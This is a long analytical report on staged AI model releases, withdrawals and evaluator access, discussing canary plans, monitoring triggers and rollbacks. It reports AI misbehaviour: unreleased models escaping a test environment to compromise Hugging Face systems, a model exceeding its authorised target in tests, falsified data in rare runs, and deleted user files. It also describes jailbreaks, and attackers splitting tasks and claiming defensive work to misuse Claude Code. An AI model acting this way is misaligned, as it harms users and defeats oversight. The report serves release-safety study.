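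xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, ran the closest match to a canary release within a first-party stage. From 1 to 14 November 2025, it sent a growing share of the traffic in its own apps to early builds of Grok 4.1. In blind tests on live traffic, people preferred the new model to the previous one 64.78 per cent of the time. When Grok 4.1 launched, VentureBeat reported that it was not yet available through xAI's public API.

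This rollout ran for two weeks at a growing percentage and included a simultaneous comparison, which is more than OpenAI has described for any of its five first-party stages. But xAI measured which answers people liked, and people can like false or dangerous answers. It also tested several preliminary builds, so some of the results may not apply to the model it launched.

### Where the comparison with software breaks down

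Even if a lab copied the software method exactly, it would face problems that a website doesn't, most obviously that attackers adapt. A software bug usually behaves the same way whether or not engineers are looking for it, but an attacker can behave well during the canary release and wait for the full one. Useful jailbreaks also take time to find and then spread quickly, so a low rate of misuse in the first week is a poor predictor of the rate in the third month.

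A small sample may not keep attackers out. If a lab gives a model to a random 1 per cent of accounts, someone with 100 accounts has a 63 per cent chance of getting access through at least one (1 − 0.99^100). The lab can reduce this risk by drawing only from accounts that existed before it announced the model. In its reasoning about canaries, Google assumes that damage grows with the share of traffic exposed, and it notes that its arithmetic leaves out incidents such as data leaks. Severe misuse of a model is more like a data leak than a slow website, because one person with access may be enough to cause it.

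A lab's model can also cause harm outside the product it monitors. CrowdStrike's update crashed the machines that received it, and the company could count the sensors that stopped connecting. But if an agent helps write a fraudulent email, the victim may never have used the lab's product.

The new model can also affect the control group. Suppose two programmers share a project and only one has the new model. If that model writes faulty code, the other programmer's agent has to work with it, and both groups' results get worse. Google describes a similar problem with websites, in which the new version's reply changes the user's next request, which then goes to the old version. A lab can avoid much of this by giving everyone in a team or company the same model, though it then needs more sessions for a reliable comparison.

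Quality is hard to measure too. A failed web request is usually bad, though Google warns that "page not found" errors can come from a mistyped link. A rise in a model's refusals is much more ambiguous, because the model may be blocking a larger share of attacks, receiving more attacks, or refusing honest users' requests. User preferences can be misleading. OpenAI's A/B tests favoured an update to GPT-4o that flattered people too much, and adding more users to the test would not have helped, because users liked the flattery. The company launched the update on the strength of those results despite the doubts of some expert testers, then withdrew it within days.

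A safe result in one harness may also fail to carry over to another. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes that made its coding agent worse in March and April 2026:

- Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to make the agent respond faster.
- A bug repeatedly deleted the agent's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, so it forgot why it had made its choices.
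- A new instruction told the agent to write no more than 25 words between tool calls.

None of these changes affected the API, so the same models performed worse in Anthropic's own harness than developers could get them to perform elsewhere. Models could just as easily perform better in the harness than elsewhere.

Anthropic's staff had not caught the problems first. The instruction about length passed several weeks of internal testing, and only a broader set of tests later showed a 3 per cent drop on one evaluation. Unrelated experiments hid the reasoning bug from staff who tried to reproduce it. Because the three changes reached different users at different times, their combined effect looked like a vague general decline. Anthropic has since promised to have more employees use the exact public version, and to add "soak periods" and gradual rollouts for changes that might make the agent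 less capable.

In a software canary, early users normally get the same product as later users. But when a lab extends a model from its own agent products to its API, the model runs in thousands of harnesses the lab has never tested, so the API release needs its own canary.

### A model release that would deserve the name

The following example plan is for a lab with a large agent product and a model somewhat more capable than its last. The figures are illustrative, and a lab would have to adjust them to the model's dangers. The lab first replays old conversations and writes down its forecasts, then moves through five stages.

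| Stage | In the lab's own products | In the API | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Employees using the public version | Nobody | 7 days |
| Canary | 1% of users | Nobody | 7 days |
| First expansion | 10% of users | 1% of customers | 7 days |
| Second expansion | 50% of users | 10% of customers | 7 days |
| General release | Everyone except a 1% control group | Everyone | 4 weeks, until the control group joins |

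This schedule takes 21 days from the first outside user to general release, six fewer than API developers waited for GPT-5.2-Codex. A few API customers would get the model after only a week. The lab would choose them from different industries and types of harness, so that they weren't all coding tools. It would also cap their use so that one large customer couldn't turn a 1 per cent sample into a mass release.

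The lab chooses users at random from accounts that predate the announcement, selecting whole teams where people share work. It tells them which model they have and lets them decline it, but nobody can volunteer. During the first three outside stages, it picks an equally large control group on the old model and monitors both groups equally closely. When comparing the groups, it counts people who decline, and requests that fallback routing sends elsewhere, in their original group. The last 1 per cent of users wait another four weeks so that the lab still has a comparison when slower harms appear.

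Six measures would be enough to start with:

- serious flags from misalignment monitoring
- attempts to get round a denied action
- sessions in which the user stops the agent and undoes its work
- requests that the misuse checks block
- false claims of finished work, from a random sample that people read
- tasks that fail

User ratings can guide the product team, but a good rating can't cancel out a bad result on any of the six. The lab writes the limits into the release system before the first outside stage:

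| Trigger | Automatic response |
|---|---|
| A flag at the monitor's highest severity that no reviewer dismisses within an hour | Return all users to the old model |
| Any measure worse than in the control group, at the 0.1% significance level | Stop new sessions with the new model |
| Serious flags in more than 1 in 1,000 sessions, whatever the control group shows | Stop new sessions with the new model |
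| Monitoring covers less than 99% of sessions, or reviewers fall a day behind | Admit no more users |

The lab uses a strict significance level, 0.1 per cent, because it checks so often. Six measures checked daily for a week make 42 comparisons. At the usual 5 per cent level, about two would raise a false alarm on average even if the models were equally good. At 0.1 per cent, the chance of any false alarm that week is at most 4.2 per cent. The test would still usually detect a doubling of GPT-6 Astra's simulated rate of serious flags within about two days, if 400,000 people in each group ran one session a week and the sessions were independent. A person investigates results that pass the 5 per cent level but not the 0.1 per cent level.

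The third trigger covers faults that affect both groups, such as a broken sandbox, because comparing the groups would miss them. The fourth prevents the lab from treating missing data as a good result.

The release system can stop a stage automatically, but restarting it requires approval from someone who isn't responsible for the launch date. Before the canary begins, the lab publishes its limits for accidents and unauthorised actions. It gives its limits for misuse to an external evaluator and publishes them only after the release is over, because an attacker who knew them could stay just below them. Changes to the system prompt, the harness or the safeguards go through the same stages. In an emergency, the lab can shorten the stages to an hour with staff and an hour with 1 per cent of users. CrowdStrike's file spent less than an hour with either group before its full release.

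The lab also has to rehearse switching back to the old model. It keeps enough computing capacity to run that model for everyone, and checks that an unfinished task can stop safely or continue on it.

The plan's main drawback is that most subscribers would wait up to three weeks for a model they may regard as part of what they pay for, perhaps while a rival offers its newest model to everyone. Letting the most eager users join early would reduce complaints, but it would fill the first stage with volunteers and bias the comparison with the control group. A lab could instead offer these users a separate early-access group and exclude that group's results when deciding whether to expand the release.

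## Finding a fault and withdrawing the model

When monitoring reveals a fault, a lab can change the harness, send some requests to an older model, suspend accounts, or withdraw the new model from everyone. Changing the harness helps only people who use it. The lab can do the other three for any model that runs on its servers, including one it sells through the API. So being able to withdraw a model is not in itself a reason to keep it out of the API.

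### Four responses

| Response | What changes | Possible through the API? | Who pays for a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness change | Instructions, tools, permissions or default settings | Only for customers who use the lab's harness | Everyone who uses that harness |
| Fallback routing | Which model answers certain requests | Yes | People whose harmless requests look suspicious |
| Account suspension | Who can send requests | Yes | The user, or sometimes a whole organisation |
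| Withdrawal | Whether anyone can use the model | Yes | Every user of the model |

The right response depends on where the fault is. The lab can fix a badly worded instruction by changing the harness, and it can respond to a group of hackers by suspending their accounts. If the model picked up a bad habit in training, new instructions may suppress it for a while, but the lab will probably have to roll users back to the previous version.

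A first-party product makes a rollback less disruptive, mainly because the lab chooses the default model. The lab can switch everyone who uses the default to an older model overnight, without asking them to do anything. An outside program usually names a particular model in each request, so if the lab withdraws that model, the requests fail until a developer changes the name. The lab could keep the name and send the requests to an older model, but the developer may have written and tested the program around the newer one.

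An outage gives some idea of what an outside company's customers would see if a lab withdrew a model. On 20 July 2026, some users' requests to GPT-5.3-Codex on GitHub failed or stopped partway because of errors at its model supplier, according to GitHub's *Disruption with GPT 5.3 Codex* (2026). GitHub could not fix the model itself and had to wait for the supplier to confirm that the problem was over.

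Withdrawing a model can also break users' setups inside the lab's own product. In July 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-5.4 from Codex on 31 August for people who signed in with ChatGPT, but keep it in the API. In *Белешке о издању* (2026), the Serbian edition of its release notes, OpenAI told users to update saved settings, custom agents and scheduled tasks that relied on the model. They had a month to do this, but in an emergency rollback they might get no notice.

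A rollback also needs an older model to go back to. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, one business customer complained about losing GPT-5.3-Codex, having switched back to it because GPT-5.4 wrote worse code for the company's purposes and used up the company's usage allowance too quickly. A lab can keep a retired model running in reserve after removing it from the menu, but it must then set aside computing capacity for a model that nobody can choose.

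### How long detection and repair took

The dates below come from the labs' own accounts: OpenAI's explanation of the GPT-4o update that flattered users, Anthropic's review of Claude Code, and Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025).

| Fault | Began | Lab recognised it | Lab reversed or stopped it | Who noticed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o flattered users | 24 April 2025 | 27 April | 28–29 April | Some testers had doubts before launch; users complained afterwards |
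| Claude Code reasoned less by default | 4 March 2026 | Over the following weeks | 7 April | Users |
| Claude Code lost its earlier reasoning | 26 March 2026 | By 10 April | 10 April | Users |
| Claude Code had to write too briefly | 16 April 2026 | By 20 April | 20 April | Anthropic, while investigating users' complaints |
| Spies used Claude Code to break into organisations | No start date given | Mid-September 2025 | Over about ten days | Anthropic |

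### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI finished sending the update to ChatGPT users on a Friday. It then monitored early use and feedback, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. VentureBeat (2025) reported widespread complaints that ChatGPT had become so agreeable that it supported delusions and destructive ideas.

Owning ChatGPT helped OpenAI detect the fault less than one might expect. The company had no pre-release test for sycophancy, and the product's ratings had probably helped cause the problem, because OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down when training this version. It believes this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Ratings from a small trial then made the update look good. Users' complaints in their own words were more informative than either set of ratings.

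Running the product did help OpenAI reverse the change faster. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's system prompt, which reduced much of the harm while engineers prepared the full rollback to the earlier model. The rollback began on Monday and took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable. Developers write the system prompts for outside apps, so OpenAI could not have changed the prompts in thousands of apps in one night, though it could still have withdrawn the model from them.

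Afterwards OpenAI committed to blocking launches over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when it could not measure them well and the trial results were good. It also planned an "alpha" phase in which users could choose to try some models before launch and give direct feedback. This would collect more of the kind of comments that exposed this fault, though volunteers might be unusually tolerant of it.

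### Three faults in Claude Code

Anthropic took much longer. Users began reporting in early March 2026 that Claude Code had got worse, and the company did not remove the last of the three faults until 20 April.

In the earliest change, Anthropic deliberately lowered the default amount of reasoning because the agent sometimes thought for so long that the screen appeared to freeze. It told users within the product. When they complained, it first made the setting easier to find, but most people kept the default, so Anthropic restored a higher one after 34 days. Because the lab controlled the default, it could fix the fault for everyone at once, though changing the default was also how the fault had reached nearly all users.

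The bug that deleted Claude's earlier reasoning was harder to find. It had passed human and automated code review and several kinds of testing, and investigators needed over a week to confirm the cause. Anthropic later asked two of its models to review the faulty code. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when given all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

Six days after fixing that bug, Anthropic introduced the instruction that made Claude write too briefly, so users had a new reason to complain just as an old one went away. A lab should probably hold back other changes while it is still looking for the cause of a decline.

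Some users had better evidence than the company's tests provided. InfoQ (2026) reported that one user, Stella Laurenzo, had analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. Laurenzo found that Claude had moved from studying code before changing it to editing straight away. Anthropic's review did not confirm every claim in the analysis, but the symptoms matched closely. By then Anthropic had lost some goodwill because of the delay. Fortune (2026) reported that several heavy users had cancelled their subscriptions, and that some felt the company had "gaslit" them.

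Claude Code, the first-party product, helped with detection through its feedback command. Anthropic credits people who used the command, along with those who posted examples its engineers could reproduce, with making the repairs possible. The API also helped, because Anthropic quickly established that it was working normally, which suggested that the fault was in the harness rather than the model. During a first-party stage, a lab has no outside API customers to provide that comparison, so it should run the same model in a plain harness itself.

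Once Anthropic knew the causes, it could reverse them without asking any outside developer to change a program. An earlier set of faults, from August and September 2025, shows that a lab can also have this advantage outside its agent products. In one of them, a routing error sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. Anthropic deployed a repair on 4 September and completed it by 16 September on Google Cloud and its own platforms, including its API. When it published its account, it was still extending the repair to Amazon Bedrock, where another company provides the service. For this kind of fault, who runs the servers matters more than whether people reach the model through an app or an API.

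Privacy controls slowed that investigation because Anthropic's engineers could not freely read the conversations in which Claude had gone wrong, particularly those that users had not submitted as feedback. A feedback button in the lab's own product lets users share such conversations with engineers.

### Espionage through Claude Code

In the espionage case, Anthropic was the first to notice the attacks. It concluded that a group sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and had broken into a few of them. MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues cyberattacks, dates the campaign to September 2025. Anthropic detected it in the middle of that month but gives no start date, so it is unclear how long the attackers had gone unnoticed.

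The attackers told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Their own software divided each attack into small jobs, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked, and gave these to separate Claude agents. Each job looked legitimate on its own. Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the hands-on work. In one example, it spent one to four hours finding a weakness and building a way to exploit it, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result and approving the attack.

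Approval steps in a harness could not have prevented this, because they protect a user from an agent that goes too far, and here the user was the attacker. Claude's unreliability was more of an obstacle. It often exaggerated what it had found and sometimes reported passwords that did not work, so the attackers had to check its results, which they would not have to do with a more reliable model.

Anthropic says it detected the attack because the activity was sustained. At its peak the group made thousands of requests, several per second. Far more data went into Claude than came out, which suggested that it was analysing stolen material. A lab can see all of this on its servers, so Anthropic could probably have caught the same campaign through its API. Claude Code may have made it easier to connect the sessions, but Anthropic does not say that it did.

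The product does not seem to have made the response faster either. Anthropic investigated for ten days and banned accounts as it identified them, which a lab can do equally well with API customers. Withdrawing the model would have stopped the group immediately but cut off every other user. Banning accounts was more proportionate, although the group could keep using any account Anthropic had not yet identified.

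### Routing suspected attackers to GPT-5.2

Fallback routing is a milder response than suspension, because the user still gets an answer. OpenAI used it in Codex from the launch of GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. Classifiers looked for signs of suspicious cyber activity, and OpenAI sent high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, the company expected this to affect "a very small portion of traffic" but acknowledged that harmless work might set off the classifiers.

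At first the checks mostly applied to whole accounts. A developer whose work looked suspicious could lose access to the new model for unrelated tasks too. They could regain it by verifying their identity to join the trusted access programme. OpenAI planned to check individual requests instead in most cases. It had begun to tell users about the switch in a test version of the command-line program, but had not yet added notices everywhere.

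Some people therefore discovered the routing themselves. In *Ask HN* (2026), a post on the technology forum Hacker News, a paying Codex user described working normally until the afternoon of 12 February, when the agent became much slower and felt different. The user turned on detailed logging and found that GPT-5.2 was answering. The user then verified their identity, but the same thing later happened again. On OpenAI's forum, another user alleged that the company had used false accusations to take the model back.

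Silent routing also makes user feedback from the first stage less reliable. A user who complains that GPT-5.3-Codex has become slow or careless may be describing GPT-5.2, so the lab has to check which model answered before it treats the complaint as evidence about the new model.

OpenAI's page gives no rate for wrongly routed users. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) collects public reports from February to April and describes dozens of false flags, including one on a user tidying up an interface and another on a user optimising a machine-learning model for a competition. These reports establish that the problem existed, but they can't show how common it was because they leave out users who were routed correctly, didn't notice, or didn't complain.

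An error that affects a very small share of traffic can affect a larger share of users. If a classifier wrongly flags one harmless session in a thousand, and the flags are independent, someone who runs 80 sessions a month has about an 8 per cent chance of at least one false flag that month (1 − 0.999^80). Anthropic's routing error of August 2025, which was unrelated to safety checks, had the same effect on a larger scale. It initially affected 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests, and 16 per cent in the worst hour, but about 30 per cent of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong server. A lab that reports false flags should therefore count the people affected as well as the requests.

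The benefit is also uncertain. GPT-5.2 scored only about ten percentage points below GPT-5.3-Codex on OpenAI's capture-the-flag exercises, so an attacker diverted to GPT-5.2 still had a capable model. A liar may also satisfy the classifiers more easily than an honest but careless programmer. Vaughan advises developers to avoid false flags by stating in their prompts and project files that the work is defensive, but the spies who used Claude Code told it much the same thing.

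The timing offers some support for a first-party stage. OpenAI introduced the routing while GPT-5.3-Codex was still unavailable through the API, so Codex users exposed faults in the classifiers before outside companies depended on them. In the API, a false flag could stop a customer's whole service. However, nineteen days were not enough to resolve the problem. In July, Vaughan (2026) was still listing complaints, by then about GPT-5.6. Most came from security workers and others who routinely use hacking terms in their work, and one user called the Codex app "operationally unusable" for defending networks.

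### Withdrawing Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two versions of its strongest model on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strict safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations for defensive security work. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, the US government used export controls to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced the same day that the company was disabling both models for every customer, though its other models stayed available.

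Anthropic quickly withdrew a model that it said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people, removing it from its own products, its API and outside cloud services. Offering the model through an API did not prevent a rapid shutdown, but API customers had no time to prepare.

Anthropic could not withdraw the models from only the people covered by the order, because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they connected. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), summarising an article by the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein, points out that this turned an order about foreigners into a global shutdown. A first-party stage would not have solved the problem, since a paid subscription doesn't establish nationality. But knowing the customers made a partial return easier. The government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on 26 June, five days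 before Fable 5 came back for everyone.

The finding behind the order came from researchers at Amazon, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic argued in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that this was routine defensive work. It found that less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. If so, taking Fable 5 offline deprived attackers of very little. Anthropic had a strong interest in reaching that conclusion, but others can check it by giving the same task to the other models.

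The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own products and its API the next day, after 19 days of full withdrawal. Customers of Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds waited longer. The remedy was a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time and sent blocked requests to Claude Opus 4.8. The classifier also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

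The dispute was partly about how serious a fault has to be before a lab withdraws a model. Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a draft system for scoring jailbreaks. The score depends on how much an attacker gains over existing tools, how many kinds of attack the jailbreak helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. Anthropic says the Amazon technique would score very low on the attacker's gain. The published draft does not yet specify which scores should lead to a new classifier and which to a shutdown, so two people could agree on a jailbreak's score and still disagree about what to do.

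The government's own standard was no clearer. Its order gave Anthropic no details of the government's concern. In October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that the administration had still not published its framework for AI models, so it was unclear even which models the framework covered. A lab can practise switching a model off, but it can't plan well for an order if it doesn't know the grounds for one.

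### What a rollback can't undo

The spies kept what they had taken after Anthropic banned their accounts. In one operation, they had Claude log in to a database with stolen credentials, extract password data, create a hidden account for later use and download the results. Anthropic found evidence that the group then passed its access to other teams, which might not need Claude. Only the victims could close the hidden account and change the passwords, so warning them quickly was at least as important as the bans.

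Withdrawing a model does not disable published exploits, which are pieces of code that take advantage of particular flaws. During a test before its release, GPT-6 Astra discovered and used two previously unknown vulnerabilities, and OpenAI said it was disclosing them to the software's maintainers. If a customer had used Astra to find them first and had published working exploits, withdrawing the model would have prevented it from finding more, but anyone could still have used the published code to attack the software until the maintainers released a fix and people installed it.

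Agents can also do permanent damage by accident. In July, Willison (2026) quoted OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux on a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files in Codex. The model had tried to change the setting for the home folder's location to a temporary folder, and had then deleted the real home folder by mistake. This happened most often when people gave Codex full access and ran it without the sandbox or automatic review.

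Returning those users to an older model would not have restored their files. A backup might have, and a harness could make one before the agent changes anything. This is one of the few ways a lab's own product can help reverse harm, not just prevent it. Backups can restore files on the user's computer, but they can't undo a payment or an email, and an attacker would turn the backups off.

Withdrawing a model can also leave in place things its agents set up. The hourly helper that Astra set up in OpenAI's simulation had broad permissions across several systems. If OpenAI withdrew the model, the helper would stop making decisions, but the permissions would remain until someone removed them. A lab needs a record of what its agents did to know whom to warn. If it has agreed not to keep customers' data, the customers have to keep that record themselves.

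These limits affect what a lab should test for in a first-party stage. Flattery and careless coding are reasonable faults to look for in live use, because a lab can stop them before they do much lasting damage. It makes much less sense to wait for a successful intrusion, because the data is already lost by the time the lab sees one.

### The Hugging Face incident

Some faults cause harm before a model has any customers. In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models escaped from a controlled environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. A customer-facing stage, whether in Codex or through the API, would have come too late to catch this.

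OpenAI later used the incident to design a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, and Astra never did. Sol was already available to the public when OpenAI published these figures, so the tendency was not confined to unreleased models. Customers could have run into it, but few of them give an agent an impossible hacking task with the safeguards off, as a lab does to measure a model's capabilities. To prevent a similar accident, a lab has to isolate its test systems properly and monitor its staff's agents as soon as they start using a new model.

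## What outside evaluators lose without an API, and how to give it back

A first-party stage helps the lab study a new model but makes the model harder for anyone else to study. Outside researchers usually test models with programs that call the API. While the API is closed, they have to test in the lab's own product, wait, or ask the lab for special access.

### What a sound test needs

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a new model finds security flaws better than the last one, and gives both the same 50 programs to examine. The scores are comparable only if a single model answered every request in each test and both models had the same instructions, tools and settings. A model may find a flaw once and miss it the next time, so she has to repeat each task, which takes many requests. She also needs permission to publish the results.

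The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an industry report on testing for dangerous abilities, recommends checking whether a model scored low because it lacks the ability, refused to answer, or did badly on purpose.

| What the tester needs | In a consumer agent product | Through the API |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed model version | The lab can change the model, or send a request to another one | The tester names the model in each request |
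| Known instructions | The lab writes them and may keep them private | The tester writes most of them |
| Control of tools and settings | The lab decides what users can change | The tester chooses |
| Repeated runs | By hand in a chat app, or with a script in a command-line agent | With a script |
| Volume | Up to the subscription's allowance, plus any bought credits | Up to the tester's budget and rate limit |
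| Permission to publish | Depends on the lab's terms | Depends on the lab's terms |

Willison says he prefers to use an API when he has a new model draw his pelican on a bicycle, to avoid hidden instructions. Settings also affect the drawing. At its default setting, GPT-5.5 used 39 tokens on reasoning and drew a mangled bicycle. At a much higher setting, it used 9,322 tokens, took almost four minutes, and produced a much better drawing.

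Codex is easier to test than ChatGPT, since OpenAI publishes the code of its command-line version and a tester can run it from a script. But the tester can't control what happens on OpenAI's servers. Anyone who tested GPT-5.3-Codex's hacking skills through Codex in February 2026 may have been scoring GPT-5.2 for part of the test because of fallback routing.

The scores in a launch post may not apply to the product either. OpenAI ran the tests it published for GPT-6 Astra in its research environment or through its API, and warned that ChatGPT might give slightly different output because its instructions and tools differ. OpenAI also says in a footnote that the GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT's ordinary chat differs slightly from the one in Codex and the API. So if a lab launches a model without an API, outsiders may be unable to repeat the tests behind its claims until the API opens.

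### Testing by hand

Epoch AI, a research group, has shown that a patient tester can evaluate a model on hundreds of problems without an API. For *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*, its staff entered problems by hand into Google's Gemini app. They used FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard, mostly unpublished mathematics problems that Epoch AI runs, and based the results on 338 of them. Deep Think solved 29 per cent of the problems in the three easier tiers and 10 per cent in the hardest, both records at the time.

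The app had search and code tools built in, so the scores measure the model and its tools together. It also offered only what Google called a variation of the version that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Google paid for the work, though Epoch kept editorial control.

Built-in search caused more trouble in Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities*. Grok 4 Heavy, which runs several copies of xAI's model in parallel, had no API, and the version on xAI's website searched so readily that it often found published solutions to the problems it was supposed to solve itself. xAI suggested approximating Heavy by running the standard Grok 4 several times through the API and taking the best answer. The evaluator concluded that the lack of an API for Heavy had not harmed the study much.

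In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, testers ran GPT-5 Pro by hand in the web app on 48 problems, and it solved six. When its API opened, Epoch repeated the test with its usual software. GPT-5 Pro again solved six, but only four were the same, making eight in total. The matching scores suggest that testing through the product can be good enough for a rough ranking. But the manual run missed two problems that the model solved through the API. For dangerous abilities, such misses can matter more than the overall score, because a model that finds a way to attack a power station in only one of two runs is still capable of the attack.

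The biggest disadvantage of testing by hand is that evaluators can repeat a test fewer times. In a later analysis of FrontierMath, Epoch AI had 32 runs of GPT-5 and only one of Deep Think.

Rare misbehaviour is even harder to find by hand. Before Astra's release, Apollo Research gave it a simulated research task about the welfare of AI models, and Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs. Someone who ran the task 100 times by hand would have had about a 16 per cent chance of seeing this at least once (1 − 0.9983^100). They would have needed about 1,760 runs for a 95 per cent chance, which would take about 147 hours at five minutes per run.

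Some tests also need very long runs. The UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5 on a simulated attack on a company's network, with 32 steps that would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. The model completed the attack in one of ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens. OpenAI reported that performance was still improving at that limit, so a tester who could use fewer tokens would probably have underestimated the model.

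### How much the harness changes a score

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that a model must work out without instructions. A model's score depends on how efficiently it plays compared with people. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, used a plain harness so that every lab's models would play under the same conditions, and GPT-5.6 Sol did badly.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traced much of the problem to the model's memory. After each move, the harness threw away Sol's private reasoning, so the model had to work out the game again from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. OpenAI changed two API settings, one to keep the reasoning and the other to summarise old material instead of deleting it. On the public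 games, Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent with about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI uses the same two settings in ChatGPT and Codex.

ARC Prize now reports results from both kinds of harness. The GPT-6 Astra scores below come from *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize. The GPT-6.2 Astra scores come from Mowshowitz (2026), who quoted ARC Prize's figures in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

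| Model | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, semi-private games | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

On the standard harness, Astra scored from 17.5 to 62.7 per cent, depending on how much reasoning the testers asked for. With OpenAI's memory features, it never scored below 96.7 per cent. A tester with only the standard harness and a low reasoning setting would have badly underestimated the model.

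The choice of harness can change which company seems to be ahead. The Decoder noted that Sol's new score of 38.3 per cent beat the previous record of 30.2 per cent, held by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. That comparison is a little unfair, because Sol's score is for the public games and Opus 5's appears to be for a different set, on which Sol scored 7.8 per cent with the standard harness. François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, accepted that letting each lab use its own settings could make comparisons unequal, but he thought this tolerable if testers report the settings and the cost.

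ARC Prize defends the standard harness because it tests every model the same way, and because a truly general intelligence should cope with it. OpenAI argues for testing its models with the memory features on, since that is how people use them. Both arguments are reasonable, and a tester with an API can run the test both ways, but a tester with only the lab's product has to use the harness chosen by the company whose model is being tested.

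### Testing the product and testing the model

Suppose an evaluator asks a new model in Codex to write an attack on a piece of software and gets nothing useful. The model may be unable to write the attack, or it may be able to but refuse. A classifier may also have blocked the answer, or the account may lack trusted access. The cause hardly matters for judging what an ordinary subscriber can do with Codex today, but the evaluator needs to know it to estimate how much harm would follow if someone found a jailbreak or stole the model, or if a safeguard failed in the API.

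Evaluators therefore need the model with its protections removed as well as the finished product. Before GPT-5.5's release, SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, tested it with OpenAI's biological content filters switched off, but the model itself still refused so often on one set of tasks that SecureBio could draw only limited conclusions. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) could work around refusals because OpenAI gave it two versions of the model, one close to the launch version and one that refused less. In its hacking tests, CAISI switched to the second whenever the first refused.

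But tests of the bare model can't establish whether the product is safe to use. They leave out protections such as Auto-review. They can also miss dangers that come from a good harness, since a model that seems mediocre in a plain test may do much better with the memory and tools Codex gives it.

The protections also need outside testing, as GPT-5.5 shows. The UK AI Security Institute took six hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then changed its safeguards several times and intended the institute to check the final safeguards. But the version it supplied had a configuration fault, so the institute could not tell whether the changes worked, and OpenAI released the model anyway.

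Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) objected that the public had only OpenAI's word that the safeguards were good enough. OpenAI could point out that the final safeguards blocked all the serious jailbreaks other outside testers had found. But blocking jailbreaks that have already been reported is easier than withstanding a new attempt by experts, which the institute would have made. Access to the model did little good here without access to the finished safeguards and time to test them before launch.

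### Who gets in early, and for how long

Labs invite some evaluators to test a model before its release, so a first-party stage may make no difference to them. METR had access to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max from 4 November 2025, fifteen days before Codex users and a month before ordinary API developers.

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the Substack writer miclchen, collects the access times that labs and evaluators had published. Miclchen used Claude Opus 4.6 for the research and checked some entries by hand. The table shows a selection, with Astra added from OpenAI's system card. The dates for GPT-5.5 match OpenAI's own.

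| Model | Evaluator | Published time |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview (2024) | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 (2025) | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5 (2025) | METR | 3 weeks of testing, starting 4 weeks before release |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (2025) | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 (2026) | SecureBio | 8 days |
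| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | Apollo Research | 3 days |

These durations may not be typical, since many evaluations have no published duration, but they are well short of what the EU recommends. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, as miclchen quotes it, describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most serious risks and testing methods. AEF-1, a 2025 standard for evaluations, gives the same figure for substantially new systems. SecureBio had eight days with GPT-5.5, including six weekdays. Only METR's access to GPT-5 came close, with 20 weekdays between the first version it received and the launch.

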